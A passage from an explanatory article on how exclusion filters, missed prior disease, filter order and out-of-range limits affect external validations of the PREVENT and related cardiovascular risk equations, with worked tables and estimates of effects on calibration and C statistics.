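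The paper's observed and predicted risks cover different lengths of time. For Hispanic patients, it compares a predicted ten-year risk of 5.8% with an observed risk of 5.5%, which is 2,249 events divided by 40,897 patients followed for an average of 7.7 years. At a constant rate, 5.5% in 7.7 years is about 7.1% in ten, which would turn a slight overestimate into an underestimate. For Chinese patients, the same rough correction lowers the ratio of predicted to observed risk from 1.54 to about 1.3, so PREVENT would still overestimate their risk.

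Short follow-up may also explain part of the low slope among people with no recorded race or ethnicity, who had the shortest average follow-up, at 6.6 years. They stayed in the study because PREVENT doesn't use race. Patients with no recorded cholesterol were excluded, and nobody knows how well PREVENT would have predicted their risk. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that patients with incomplete data might differ systematically from the ones they studied, but they still emphasise in their conclusion how well PREVENT generalises, having tested it on 48% of the people with no recorded disease.

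### The same filter, very different losses

Excluding people with recorded prior disease removed 1.6% of patients at Sutter and 9.7% of people in NHANES. Heart disease was probably not six times as common in the survey, and the two definitions differ. Sutter counted only diagnoses recorded during two years, while NHANES participants were asked about their past. The share removed in Framingham was higher still, at 18.3%, partly because SCORE2 also excludes people with diabetes.

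The filter for out-of-range values removed 12.8% of complete records at Sutter and 1.4% in NHANES, though both studies used PREVENT. Ren and colleagues may have moved extreme values to the nearest limit before scoring, as they did when they prepared a second dataset.

In the Sutter data, prior disease seems to be a minor filter and range restriction a substantial one, but the NHANES figures suggest the reverse. Neither set of percentages can safely be applied to a new dataset.

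### Why the order of the filters matters

A person can fail more than one filter, but a flow chart counts each person once, at the first filter they fail. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have had heart disease and 400 have no cholesterol result, with 60 in both groups. If the analysts filter on prior disease first, they remove 100 people (10%), then 340 of the remaining 900 (38%) for missing data. If they filter on missing data first, they remove 400 people (40%), then only 40 of the remaining 600 (7%) for prior disease. Either way, 560 people are left.

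The Framingham data contain a real overlap of this kind. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Framingham Heart Study Longitudinal Data Documentation* (2021) lists 254 people with diabetes at the third examination, 360 with coronary heart disease and 69 who had had a stroke. These add up to 683, but Rojo and colleagues removed 596, so some people must have had more than one condition. Assuming they used the same records, a diabetes filter would have removed 254 people if it ran first and between 167 and 236 if it ran after the cardiovascular filter.

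At Sutter, the number of people removed for out-of-range values depends on the order of the filters. Yan and colleagues removed incomplete records first, so the 53,091 people removed for out-of-range values don't include anyone with missing data, such as a woman with a body mass index of 43 and no cholesterol result. If people with incomplete records were out of range as often as those with complete records, about 97,000 of the 754,584 would have been outside PREVENT's limits. That is a rough guess, since untested patients may well be healthier.

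The order of the filters doesn't affect the final sample as long as each filter relies on fixed facts about a person, but it can if a step alters the data. For example, analysts who fill in missing cholesterol values before checking the limits may remove someone because her estimated cholesterol is 125 mg/dL, below PREVENT's minimum of 130.

Applying exclusions in inconsistent orders also makes studies hard to combine. *10 Practical Considerations for the Conduct of Multi‐National/Database Studies in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Man and Pottegård, 2025) describes a study in which each site used a different order. When a reviewer asked for a single flow chart, the team could not produce one without rebuilding the cohorts at several sites. The paper recommends agreeing on one order beforehand.

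Applying the filters in a fixed order makes the counts comparable but hides how many people fail more than one filter. Researchers can show this overlap by also reporting how many people fail each filter on its own. *Inclusion and Exclusion Criteria of Clinical Trials for Insomnia* tested each criterion separately on 871 people with sleep problems, then added the criteria one at a time. Some software makes this easy. FinnGen's *Examples on cohort building with Atlas*, a guide for users of a Finnish genetic database, describes a report that can switch between the step-by-step losses and the overlaps.

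### What a merged step hides

Rojo and colleagues give a single figure, 905, for people with missing values or values outside the permitted range. The NHLBI documentation allows a rough split. At the third examination, 236 people had no HDL result and 214 had no total cholesterol result, while age, sex, blood pressure and smoking status were complete. At most 450 of the 905 therefore had missing data, even if nobody lacked both results, and at least 455 were out of range. Laboratories usually measure both from one blood sample, so most people who lacked one result probably lacked the other. If everyone without a total cholesterol result also lacked an HDL result, at least 669 of the 905, or 74%, were out of range.

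The limits also included age. SCORE2 is for people aged 40 to 69, and Rojo and colleagues kept those aged 45 to 70 because the dataset had too few younger people. Participants at the third examination were aged 44 to 81, and at least a quarter were 67 or older, so many of the 905 were probably just too old for SCORE2. At Sutter and in NHANES, the first step removed such people, so they do not count as losses in the table's last row. Framingham's 66.1% therefore isn't comparable with the other two figures, and the share of SCORE2's target population that remained was probably higher.

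The merged count also hides how much of the loss the researchers could have avoided, for example by estimating the missing cholesterol values.

NHLBI altered the teaching data to protect participants' privacy and describes them as "inappropriate for publication purposes", so the counts may not match those in the original study.

Analysts can merge the two kinds of loss by accident. preventr, the software that Ren and colleagues used to calculate PREVENT scores, leaves all of a person's risk estimates blank if any required value is invalid. An analyst who ran it on raw records and deleted the blank rows would get a single total that combined several problems. According to preventr's *Estimate risk of cardiovascular events*, the output also has a column naming the variables responsible, so the analyst can check those values in the original data and count the two kinds separately. Ren and colleagues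 avoided the problem by removing incomplete records before they ran the software.

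## Why are people who already have the disease excluded, and how reliable is the exclusion?

PREVENT, SCORE2 and the Pooled Cohort Equations all predict a first cardiovascular event, so researchers exclude people who have already had one. Identifying these people in the data is difficult, and researchers who miss them may blame the model for errors that come from the sample.

### What changes after an event

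Risk rises sharply after a first event. Hageman, McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of recurrent atherosclerotic cardiovascular event risk*, developed SMART2, a model for people who already have disease of the arteries. Their 8,355 patients at a hospital in Utrecht had 24 new heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 people per year, and the rate in the test cohorts was 30 to 63. The Sutter patients, who had no recorded disease, had about 4.5 atherosclerotic events per 1,000 per year, judging by Yan and colleagues' counts. The Utrecht patients were eight years older on average and the two studies counted events differently, but these differences probably explain only part of the fivefold gap.

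Treatment also changes the measurements that go into the model. In SWEDEHEART, a Swedish heart registry and one of the SMART2 test cohorts, about 95% of patients took a statin and the median total cholesterol was 4.0 mmol/L. At Sutter, a quarter of patients took a statin and the average was about 4.9 mmol/L. The SWEDEHEART patients were at much higher risk but had lower cholesterol, so a model that predicts lower risk from lower cholesterol would underestimate their risk.

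Blood pressure loses most of its predictive value in people who already have the disease. In PREVENT, an extra 10 mm Hg above 130 multiplies a man's odds of an event by about 1.18. In SMART2, the same increase multiplies the rate of new events by 1.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Blood-pressure drugs are a likely reason, though the study didn't test this.

### Models for people with established disease or diabetes

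SMART2 covers people aged 40 to 80 with established arterial disease. It uses most of the familiar predictors and adds which arteries are affected, the number of years since the first diagnosis and a blood marker of inflammation. These patients already have a reason to take a statin, so the score instead helps doctors decide whose treatment to intensify. In three large cohorts, using it this way worked better than intensifying treatment for everyone or for no one, at risk thresholds from 20% to 50%.

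Ranking these patients by risk is difficult, perhaps because they all share one of the strongest risk factors. SMART2's C statistic ranged from 0.61 to 0.77 across the test cohorts. The model also underestimated risk in Norwegian patients with a recent stroke and Spanish patients with a recent coronary event. Hageman and colleagues attribute this to timing, since the Utrecht patients had stable disease. Even a model made for people with prior disease can therefore be wrong for those with a recent event.

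For diabetes, the European counterpart is SCORE2-Diabetes, which adds age at diagnosis, HbA1c and eGFR to the SCORE2 predictors, according to *Beyond SCORE2*. It still predicts first events. *Integrated Cardio–Renal–Metabolic Risk Profiling in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes the model as intended for adults aged 40 to 69 with type 2 diabetes but without symptomatic arterial disease or severe organ damage. That study nevertheless scored its whole cohort, including 49 people with established arterial disease, 41 with severe organ damage and 68 outside the age range (some people were in more than one group). The average calculated ten-year risk was 34.9%. The paper sensibly treats the scores as a description of the cohort and doesn't claim that they predict its future events.

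### How existing disease leaks the answer

When training data include people who already have the disease, the predictors may contain traces of it. The model can then identify an outcome that has already happened instead of predicting a future one, a problem called target leakage.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, measured the effect of target leakage in the 2022 answers of 442,067 people to a US health survey. The models had to identify respondents who said they had ever had a heart attack. Published models for this survey tend to report a C statistic near 0.89. The team trained ten models, from logistic regression to large pre-trained networks, and all ten reached 0.89 when given all 39 variables. When the team removed two variables, a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary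 heart disease and a chest CT scan, every model fell to about 0.84.

The loss was larger on a measure that reflects how many flagged people actually had a heart attack. It fell from about 0.42 to 0.26, where guessing would score 0.06. All ten models lost nearly the same amount, so the extra accuracy must have come from the two variables, regardless of the algorithm.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues count the whole 0.05 loss as leakage, which probably goes too far. Angina often comes before a heart attack, and in those cases it is a real warning sign. The survey doesn't record which came first, so we can't tell how much of the loss is leakage. This hardly matters for a first-event model, because people with diagnosed coronary disease shouldn't be in the sample.

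Leakage can also get into studies that follow people over time. Suppose a man had a heart attack in 2005, joined a new health system in 2012 and first discussed the heart attack with a cardiologist there in 2016. Researchers whose records start in 2012 may date his first heart attack to 2016. His statin prescription and low cholesterol, which are consequences of the 2005 heart attack, would then appear to predict one in 2016. An algorithm trained on enough patients like him could associate statin use with higher risk. When researchers only test PREVENT, its weights stay the same, but the false event still counts against its accuracy.

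### Three ways to find prior disease

Researchers can ask people about their medical history, search their records for diagnosis codes, or add a waiting period to the code search.

**Self-report** covers a whole lifetime, including care received elsewhere, but it depends on what people remember and what their doctors told them. *A comparison between the self-report of chronic cardiovascular diseases* checked the answers of participants in a German study against their health insurers' diagnosis codes. Answers and codes agreed well on stroke and heart attack but poorly on heart failure, and people reported less disease than the insurers had on file.

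People can fail to report disease they have or report disease they don't have. In *Validity and Reliability of Self-Reported Prevalent and Incident Cardiovascular Disease*, a study of Asian adults, people reported only 50.9% of newly diagnosed cardiovascular disease, while 98.5% of those without a diagnosis correctly reported none. The paper compares its 50.9% with "sensitivities" of 65% to 82% in Australian, Greek and Japanese cohorts, but those figures don't measure sensitivity. In the Australian cohort, doctors confirmed new disease in 188 of the 276 people who reported it. That 68% is the chance that a report is correct, and it doesn't show how many cases went unreported.

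Some people don't report whether they have the disease. In *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, Downie, Joo and colleagues (2026) excluded 226 participants in a Baltimore study for reported disease and 1,217 for missing medical history.

**Diagnosis codes** don't depend on a patient's memory, but a code exists only if the patient sought care and a doctor made the diagnosis and recorded it, and researchers can use it only if they have access to that doctor's records. Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*, compared the health records of 246,128 Americans with their insurance claims. About 59% of the recorded diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions fell in months when only one of the two sources showed any care. In the Sutter study, adding records shared by other health systems increased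 the number of outcomes found by only 2%. Either Sutter's patients rarely go elsewhere for care or the sharing is incomplete.

Both methods miss heart attacks that nobody noticed. *Sex and ethnic differences in unrecognized myocardial infarctions* cites estimates that 20% to 60% of heart attacks go undiagnosed when they happen. According to the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, systematic heart scans would find an unrecognised one in about a fifth of people over 70, although most of these are small.

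**A waiting period** is a period before follow-up in which any code for the disease counts as prior disease. If it is too short, old disease will look new. Griffiths, O'Malley and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Misclassification of incident conditions using claims data*, using insurance claims for 33,731 older women with breast cancer. With a 36-month waiting period, 20 per 1,000 appeared to develop heart failure in the three months after their cancer diagnosis. With a six-month period, 36 per 1,000 did, so nearly half of those apparently new cases were old. Apparently new heart attacks rose less, from 13 to 17 per 1,000. The effect was smaller in women without cancer, probably because a cancer diagnosis brings many medical visits at which doctors record old conditions.

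Griffiths and colleagues recommend a look-back period of at least 24 months, and the Sutter team used 24. But the evidence that two years is enough for heart disease is thin. Of the studies that Yan and colleagues cite in support, one concerns gynaecological conditions (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2020, *The effect of the look-back period for estimating incidence using administrative data*) and another concerns diabetes. Griffiths and colleagues also used 36 months as their reference standard, so they couldn't detect disease that had gone unrecorded for longer.

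A longer waiting period also excludes more people, because everyone included must have been in the data throughout. In *The effects of different lookback periods on the sociodemographic structure*, Epping, Geyer and Tetzlaff (2020) tested several lengths on 2.06 million members of a German health insurer. Requiring five years of continuous membership removed 21% of them, including 32% to 43% of people under 45 but at most 3% of those aged 75 and over. It also removed a high proportion of people whose qualifications were unknown, many of whom had foreign degrees or temporary jobs. The difference in heart attack rates between income groups shrank as a result, and Epping and colleagues warn that a long waiting period may hide part of the real difference.

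### Why do Sutter and NHANES differ so much?

The prior-disease filter removed 1.6% of patients at Sutter and 9.7% of participants in NHANES. The published figures allow a rough check of four possible reasons for this difference.

*The survey sample is older than the population.* NHANES recruits extra people from some groups, including older adults, and the 9.7% is an unweighted share of participants. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used the same survey rounds. In its sample, 28% of participants had a predicted risk of 10% or more, but they represent only 19% of the matching US population. (The paper prints the population figures under the wrong headings. They are reassigned here in the only way that fits its average ages.) If prior disease is over-represented to the same degree,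 the 9.7% becomes about 6.6%, which is still four times the Sutter figure.

Better health among Sutter's patients is unlikely to explain much. They had about 7.7 cardiovascular events per 1,000 people per year during follow-up, compared with about 6.4 in the cohorts PREVENT's developers used to validate the model, and the average ages were similar. Some of Sutter's events may have been old disease that doctors recorded late, but in that case the filter had missed it.

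The evidence suggests that diagnosis codes capture more disease than patients' own reports do. *Prevalence of Risk Factors and Established Cardiovascular Disease* (Yang, Admassu and colleagues, 2025) compared participants in All of Us, a large US research programme, with those in a later round of NHANES. Every condition except stroke was more prevalent by diagnosis codes in All of Us than by self-report in NHANES. The All of Us participants were about ten years older, which explains some of the difference. The team also counted any code from before the survey date, however old, whereas Sutter's counted codes from only two years.

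The most important reason the exclusion misses people appears to be that the two-year waiting period is too short. At 7.7 events per 1,000 people per year, about 1.5% of Sutter's patients would have had a new event during those two years even if none of them had any earlier disease. The filter removed 1.6%, so new events could account for nearly everyone it removed, yet a population of this age and size must include many people with old heart attacks. The calculation uses the event rate of patients with complete records, who may be sicker than the rest. If the true rate was half as high, new events would account for about half of the people removed.

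The two studies may also have counted different conditions as prior disease. The Sutter team used the codes for the events that PREVENT predicts, which may miss people with narrowed arteries who have never had a heart attack. Scheuermann and colleagues counted coronary artery disease.

The data don't show how many people with prior disease stayed in the Sutter sample. If 5% of the patients had prior disease, the filter caught at most a third of them, but nobody knows the true percentage. Finding out would require checking patients' charts or asking the patients. Yan and colleagues plan a chart review to check the diagnoses they counted as outcomes, which could answer this question if it also covered the years before follow-up. The survey can't serve as a benchmark because its participants also forget some diseases or never learn they have them.

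### How missed disease can look like a biased model

Suppose a study has 10,000 adults, of whom 800 have prior disease. Within ten years, 30% of those 800 will have an event, compared with 6% of the other 9,200. A perfect first-event model predicts 6% for the 9,200. It also predicts 6% for people with unrecorded disease, because it has no input for past events. The table compares two health systems with identical patients but different records.

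| | Records identify 60% of prior cases | Records identify 40% of prior cases |
|---|---|---|
| People removed | 480 | 320 |
| People with prior disease who remain | 320 | 480 |
| Size of the "disease-free" sample | 9,520 | 9,680 |
| Events among people truly free of disease | 552 | 552 |
| Events among people with prior disease | 96 | 144 |
| Observed event rate | 6.8% | 7.2% |
| Predicted event rate | 6.0% | 6.0% |
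| Calibration ratio | 0.88 | 0.83 |

The model seems to underestimate risk in both systems, and by more in the second. A fairness audit might conclude that it works worse for the second system's patients, although its predictions are exactly right for all the patients it was meant for.

The 30% is realistic for recorded disease, since British patients in the SMART2 study had 34 events per 1,000 people per year, or about 29% over ten years. Unrecorded disease may be milder. Levitan, Safford and colleagues (2013) note in *Assessment tools for unrecognized myocardial infarction* that unrecognised heart attacks raise the risk of later events and death, though possibly by less than recognised ones do. If the missed cases had a 15% event rate, the observed rates would be 6.3% and 6.4%, making the two systems look almost the same. The effect also shrinks if people with missed disease are older than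 the rest, because the model then gives them higher scores.

If the exclusion missed some patients who already had the disease, that could help explain why PREVENT appeared to underestimate risk in Sutter's Black and White patients, but the model may also truly underestimate their risk.

Some evidence suggests that existing disease is detected unevenly in men and women. Men have more unrecognised heart attacks overall, but a larger share of women's heart attacks go unrecognised, according to *Sex and ethnic differences in unrecognized myocardial infarctions*. Epping and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which a ten-year waiting period lowered the apparent rate of new heart attacks by 4.2% in men and 7.3% in women, so old disease was more often counted as new in women.

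The evidence on race is mixed. *Association of Cardiovascular Disease and Long-Term Exposure to Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5)*, a study in the southeastern United States, suggests that people with less access to care may under-report strokes and heart attacks. It also cites a finding that older Black people report their strokes more reliably than White people. The argument about insurance is mostly indirect. People without stable cover leave fewer claims and see doctors less often, so their records probably show less of their disease. None of these studies compares how often records miss heart disease in insured and uninsured patients of the same health system, and the 40% in the example is an assumption.

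If analysts wrongly conclude that a model is unfair, their correction can harm patients. If they scale the predictions in each system up to match the observed event rate, patients with a true risk of 6.5% might get a score of 7.4% in the first system and 7.8% in the second. Only those in the second system would cross the 7.5% threshold for starting a blood-pressure drug, although both groups have the same true risk, which is below the threshold. Missed disease can also hide a real error in the model. A model that overestimated first-event risk by 20% in the second system would predict 7.2%, match the observed rate and pass the audit.

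## What happens when people with out-of-range values are removed?

PREVENT's developers set limits on blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index (BMI), and excluded people outside those limits from their data. Many researchers who reuse the model copy the limits. The effect depends on the measurement. Removing people with extreme cholesterol changes little, but removing people with severe obesity loses a group at high risk of heart failure. An age limit lowers the C statistic more than any other filter, though few people think of it as range restriction.

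### Three kinds of limit

Some limits exist to catch errors. A total cholesterol of 5.2 mg/dL can't be right, but 5.2 mmol/L is an ordinary result (about 200 mg/dL), so somebody probably recorded the wrong unit. Analysts should correct such a value if they can work out what happened. Otherwise, they should delete the value but keep the person, who then has missing data like anyone who wasn't tested.

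Other limits mark the edge of the data behind the model. A BMI of 43 is a real measurement, but PREVENT's developers excluded everyone at 40 or above, so their data can't show whether the equations hold there. *Combination of Cardiovascular, Kidney, and Metabolic Diseases in a Syndrome Named Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic*, a review, reports that the developers listed this exclusion as a limitation and that they found consistent links between risk factors and disease in research cohorts and in medical records. That is reassuring about the two data sources, but it doesn't compare people inside and outside the limits.

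The third kind is specific to a calculator. When BMI is out of range, the American Heart Association's online tool withholds even the scores that don't depend on BMI, but an analyst who has the published formulas can still calculate them.

Using one set of cut-offs for all three purposes causes problems. A systolic pressure of 210 mm Hg is outside PREVENT's range, but doctors do see it in patients. An analyst who deletes it as a mistake removes a sick person from the study, and the flow chart then combines typing errors and dangerously high blood pressures in one total.

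### Which equations use which limits?

Yan and colleagues, who tested PREVENT at Sutter Health, and Scheuermann and colleagues, who tested it in the national survey NHANES, list the same four limits. The formulas that MDCalc publishes show which equations use each measurement:

| Measurement | Permitted range | Total cardiovascular and atherosclerotic disease | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cholesterol | 130–320 mg/dL | Used | Not used |
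| HDL cholesterol | 20–100 mg/dL | Used | Not used |
| Systolic pressure | 90–200 mm Hg | Used | Used |
| BMI | 18.5 to under 40 | Not used | Used |

*Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* also gives a range for kidney function, an eGFR of 15 to 120, which neither validation study lists among its limits.

The Sutter team applied all four limits to a single sample and used that sample for all three outcomes. This excluded any patient with a BMI of 43 from the tests of two equations that don't use BMI, and any patient with a total cholesterol of 125 from the test of one that doesn't use cholesterol.

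In Scheuermann and colleagues' NHANES sample of 24,582 people, 1,672 (6.8%) had a BMI outside the limits, compared with 821 (3.3%) for total cholesterol, 302 (1.2%) for HDL cholesterol and 224 (0.9%) for systolic pressure. If these out-of-range values occur independently, the four limits together would remove about 12% of the sample, and a little over half of those people would be out of range only on BMI. Ren and colleagues removed 1.4% for out-of-range values from the same survey rounds, so they can hardly have removed everyone outside the BMI limits. If the same share held at Sutter, about 29,000 of the 53,091 patients removed there would have had in-range values for every measurement that the equation for total cardiovascular disease needs. The true figure is probably lower, because many of Sutter's patients are Asian, and the Asian patients in its final sample had a lower average BMI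 than the other groups.

The developers excluded people with severe obesity from the data behind every equation, including those without a BMI term. These patients are therefore outside the derivation population whichever outcome a researcher studies, and the weight for blood pressure, for instance, might be wrong for them. That is a reason to test the equation on them, although it can also be used to argue for removing them. A validation study is one of the few places where researchers could find out whether the weights are wrong, and applying the BMI limit there removes the data they would need.

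### Drop, cap, compute or refuse

When a value is out of range, researchers and doctors can drop the person from the study, move the value to the nearest limit (called capping or winsorizing), put the original value into the formula, or refuse to give a score. People who are dropped from a study or refused a score in a clinic end up with no usable prediction.

The other two responses can give identical scores or very different ones. The table shows scores from PREVENT's published formulas for four cases. Each person is 55, doesn't smoke, has no diabetes and takes no relevant drugs, and any measurement not mentioned is at the model's reference value.

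| Person and outcome | Ten-year risk, value moved to the limit | Ten-year risk, real value |
|---|---|---|
| Man, total cholesterol 120 mg/dL, systolic pressure 134: total cardiovascular disease | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Man, systolic pressure 215: total cardiovascular disease | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| Woman, BMI 50: total cardiovascular disease | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Woman, BMI 50: heart failure | 2.4% | 4.2% |

The online calculator would give none of these people a score. That is excessive for the man with low cholesterol, since entering the closest permitted value changes his calculated risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The woman's overall score doesn't depend on her BMI, so a doctor who follows the American Heart Association's advice and enters the closest permitted value gets the same score as with her real weight. But doing this lowers her heart failure score by more than 40%.

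Using the real BMI could still give an inaccurate risk. The 4.2% estimate is based on the assumption that, above a BMI of 40, each extra five points still raises the odds of heart failure by about 35%, as it does between 30 and 40, and the developers had no data to check this. Capping BMI at 40 means assuming that risk stops rising there, which seems much less plausible.

Downie and colleagues capped values at PREVENT's limits in HANDLS, a study of Black and White adults in Baltimore. They did this instead of dropping people, to reflect how a doctor would assess such patients in practice. Judging by the group's average and spread, perhaps 6% to 9% of participants had a total cholesterol below the lower limit of 130 mg/dL, and capping would have changed their scores only slightly. The BMI limits made no difference because the study used the equation for total cardiovascular disease, which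 doesn't include BMI. The study counted only deaths, so it couldn't test calibration or show whether the capped scores were too high or too low.

*Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) capped values differently, moving extremes to the 1st and 99th percentiles of its own sample of 79,497 adults aged 40 to 79 in the Kailuan study in China. If the readings roughly follow a bell curve, the upper cut-off for systolic pressure was about 180 mm Hg and the lower one for total cholesterol about 94 mg/dL. A man with a systolic pressure of 195, which PREVENT accepts, would have had it lowered to about 180, cutting his predicted odds of atherosclerotic disease by about a fifth. About 7% of participants probably had a total cholesterol below PREVENT's minimum of 130, and most of them kept their real values. Papers that report "winsorizing"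 extreme values may therefore have treated the same patient in nearly opposite ways.

PREVENT ranked people in Kailuan moderately well, with a C statistic of 0.737 in women and 0.685 in men. Its predictions were close to correct on average in women, but 1.29 times as many men had events as it predicted, a predicted-to-observed ratio of 0.77. (The paper defines its calibration ratio as predicted over observed events, but it reports 0.65 for a model that overestimates risk by 35%, which fits only observed over predicted.) Capping out-of-range values explains very little of the underprediction in men, because it lowered the blood pressure of only about one man in a hundred. Li and colleagues dropped nobody for extreme values, so their estimate at least covers the whole range of the people they studied.

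### Why a narrower range lowers the C statistic

Removing people with extreme values can lower a model's C statistic even when every prediction is right. The C statistic measures how well the model ranks pairs of people, and a narrower range leaves fewer pairs of very different people, which are easy to rank.

The size of the effect can be estimated from the spread of people's scores before the model converts them into probabilities (the x in PREVENT's equations, which is on the log-odds scale). Suppose these scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the outcome is rare and the model is perfectly calibrated. A person whose score is one point higher then has about 2.7 times the risk, so future cases come disproportionately from the top of the curve. Their scores follow the same bell curve shifted up by s², while everyone else's scores keep roughly the original distribution.

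Now pick one future case and one other person at random. The gap between their scores averages s² and has a standard deviation of s√2. The C statistic is the chance that the gap is above zero, so

C ≈ Φ(s² / s√2) = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If s is 1.0, C is 0.76. If s is 0.8, C is 0.71. The model is the same in both cases, and so is its calibration.

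When s is 1.0, removing the 1% of people with the highest scores and the 1% with the lowest reduces C from 0.76 to 0.74. The study also loses about 9% of its future cases, nearly all of them from the top 1%. Capping those scores at the cut-offs instead leaves C at 0.76, because hardly anybody's rank changes.

Among the 1,998 HANDLS participants, who were aged 30 to 64, PREVENT had a C statistic of 0.77 for cardiovascular death within ten years, and the Pooled Cohort Equations had 0.71. Because the Pooled Cohort Equations start at age 40, Downie and colleagues also ran the analysis without the 422 participants under 40. The C statistic fell to 0.73 for PREVENT and 0.67 for the Pooled Cohort Equations. Applying the Pooled Cohort Equations' age limit therefore made PREVENT look worse, although the gap between the two models stayed at 0.06.

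The published death rates imply that only about one of the 55 cardiovascular deaths was among the 422 younger people. Nearly all of the younger people survived and had low scores. The two C statistics imply that when one of these survivors was paired with someone who died, PREVENT gave the survivor the lower score about nine times out of ten. Removing the younger people took out these easy comparisons and left the harder ones between people in their forties, fifties and sixties.

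Chance may also have contributed. With so few deaths, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.71 to 0.83 before, 0.66 to 0.80 after) and overlap heavily. Participants' ages had a standard deviation of 9 years, which would fall to about 7 without the under-40s. PREVENT's weight for age is about 0.78 per decade, so by the formula C should fall from 0.77 to roughly 0.75, less than the observed fall. This calculation treats age as unrelated to the other predictors, but blood pressure tends to rise with age, so the expected fall is probably somewhat larger.

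In Kailuan, the formula helps explain why PREVENT seemed to work less well in men. The middle half of the women's predicted risks ran from 0.9% to 3.5%, and the men's from 2.1% to 6.7%. The men's risks are higher but closer together on the log-odds scale. With these spreads, a perfectly calibrated model would have a C statistic of about 0.77 in women and 0.74 in men. The observed gap was 0.05, so over half of it could come from the narrower spread of the men's scores rather than from the model being worse for men.

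### Why removing extremes changed little in NHANES

In their main analysis, Scheuermann and colleagues instead put everyone's real values, including the extreme ones, into PREVENT. They then removed people outside the four limits as a check, and neither discrimination nor calibration changed substantially.

Differences in how much each measurement changes the score explain the apparent conflict with HANDLS. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* calculated predictions for a hypothetical woman with average measurements. Her ten-year risk rises from 0.3% at age 30 to 17.4% at 79. At age 50, raising her total cholesterol from 130 to 320, the whole permitted range, increases her risk only from 1.6% to 2.2%. Raising her systolic pressure from 90 to 200 increases it from 1.4% to 8.2%, but under 1% of the NHANES sample was outside that range. The most common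 reason for removal was BMI, which isn't in the equation that Scheuermann and colleagues tested. Their filter could hardly have narrowed the spread of scores, whereas the HANDLS filter restricted age, the strongest predictor.

Age also complicates the comparison between studies. Scheuermann and colleagues' sample had 24,582 people, but Ren and colleagues counted only 23,920 people aged 30 to 79 in the same survey rounds, before removing anyone for illness or missing data. Scheuermann and colleagues' sample must therefore include people outside PREVENT's age range, probably several thousand, which would raise the C statistic. They report a C statistic of 0.89 for cardiovascular death and 0.81 on the ten-year measure closest to the one in HANDLS, compared with 0.77 in Baltimore. Some of the difference between 0.81 and 0.77 probably comes from the participants' ages, so it doesn't show that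 PREVENT suits the country better than it suits Baltimore.

The NHANES result is good evidence that the usual limits don't distort the overall figures much, at least when the outcome is death, but weak evidence that PREVENT is accurate for people outside those limits. Suppose the model predicts the right number of events for the 88% of people inside the limits, and the other 12% have 1.3 times as many events as predicted. If both groups have the same average predicted risk, the whole sample has 1.04 times as many events as predicted, and removing the out-of-range group lowers this to 1.00. Most researchers would call that difference trivial, but the model would badly underestimate risk for one person in eight. Finding such an error requires separate results for the out-of-range group, and the published paper gives only that group's demographic characteristics and the overall results.

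### Who is lost at the extremes?

Patients with very high blood pressure or cholesterol lose less than one might expect when a calculator gives them no score. Very high LDL cholesterol calls for a statin whatever the score, and the American Heart Association notes that blood pressure of 140/90 or higher likewise calls for medication. A man with a systolic pressure of 215 might still need a score for a decision about statins, but doctors would want to lower his blood pressure first.

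Removing people with very low cholesterol matters more for blood pressure decisions than for lipid decisions. Most people with a total cholesterol under 130 have an LDL below 70, and the lipid guideline doesn't use PREVENT for them. But if they have stage 1 hypertension, the decision about drugs depends on their score, which the calculator can't produce. Some of them probably have low cholesterol because they take statins, so their doctors already thought they were at risk.

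Removing people with a systolic blood pressure below 90 excludes some with a high risk of heart failure. In PREVENT's heart failure equation for men, the predicted odds are about twice as high at a pressure of 90 as at 110, perhaps because a weak heart can cause low pressure.

The largest loss is among people with severe obesity (a BMI of 40 or more), who have no automatic recommendation like the one for high blood pressure. MDedge's *Severe obesity persists, takes high cardiovascular toll* describes a British study that followed more than 260,000 adults with overweight or obesity for a median of 10.9 years. People with severe obesity had about three times the risk of heart failure and of death from cardiovascular disease as people who were overweight. They were also poorer, had more other illnesses, and were more often women (74% against 70%).

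These figures also allow a rough check on capping. Other things equal, PREVENT's formulas give a woman with a BMI of 45 about 2.4 times the odds of heart failure of a woman with a BMI of 27, and a man about 3.0 times. Capping BMI at 40 reduces both figures to around 2. The British result is closer to the uncapped figures, but it can't settle the question because obesity also raises risk through high blood pressure and diabetes, which PREVENT counts separately. Direct evidence has been scarce. *Prospective Associations of Obesity and Obesity Severity With 9 Cardiovascular Outcomes* (Dardari, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled data on 289,875 people because long-term outcomes in severe obesity were still incompletely described.

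The heart failure equation also mainly flags people with obesity. When researchers applied PREVENT to American survey data, 15 million adults had an elevated risk of heart failure, and most had a BMI above 30, according to HealthDay's *PREVENT Equations Classify 15 Million at Elevated Risk for Heart Failure* (2024). With everything else equal, a person's ten-year heart failure score stays flat or falls slightly as BMI rises to 30, then climbs steadily up to 39.9. The calculator gives no score above that.

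This gap can become a treatment problem when guidelines rely on the model. The *2025 Brazilian evidence-based guideline on the management of obesity* recommends choosing anti-obesity treatment according to cardiovascular risk, considering both heart failure and atherosclerotic disease. PREVENT is its preferred score for estimating that risk, but only for patients with a BMI under 40. This restriction matches the derivation data, but it means doctors need another way to judge risk in patients with the most severe obesity.

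Validation studies that copy the limit can't help those doctors. Sutter's final sample has nobody with a BMI of 40 or more, and reweighting the remaining patients can't make up for their absence.

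## Who is lost when incomplete records are dropped, and is filling the gaps better?

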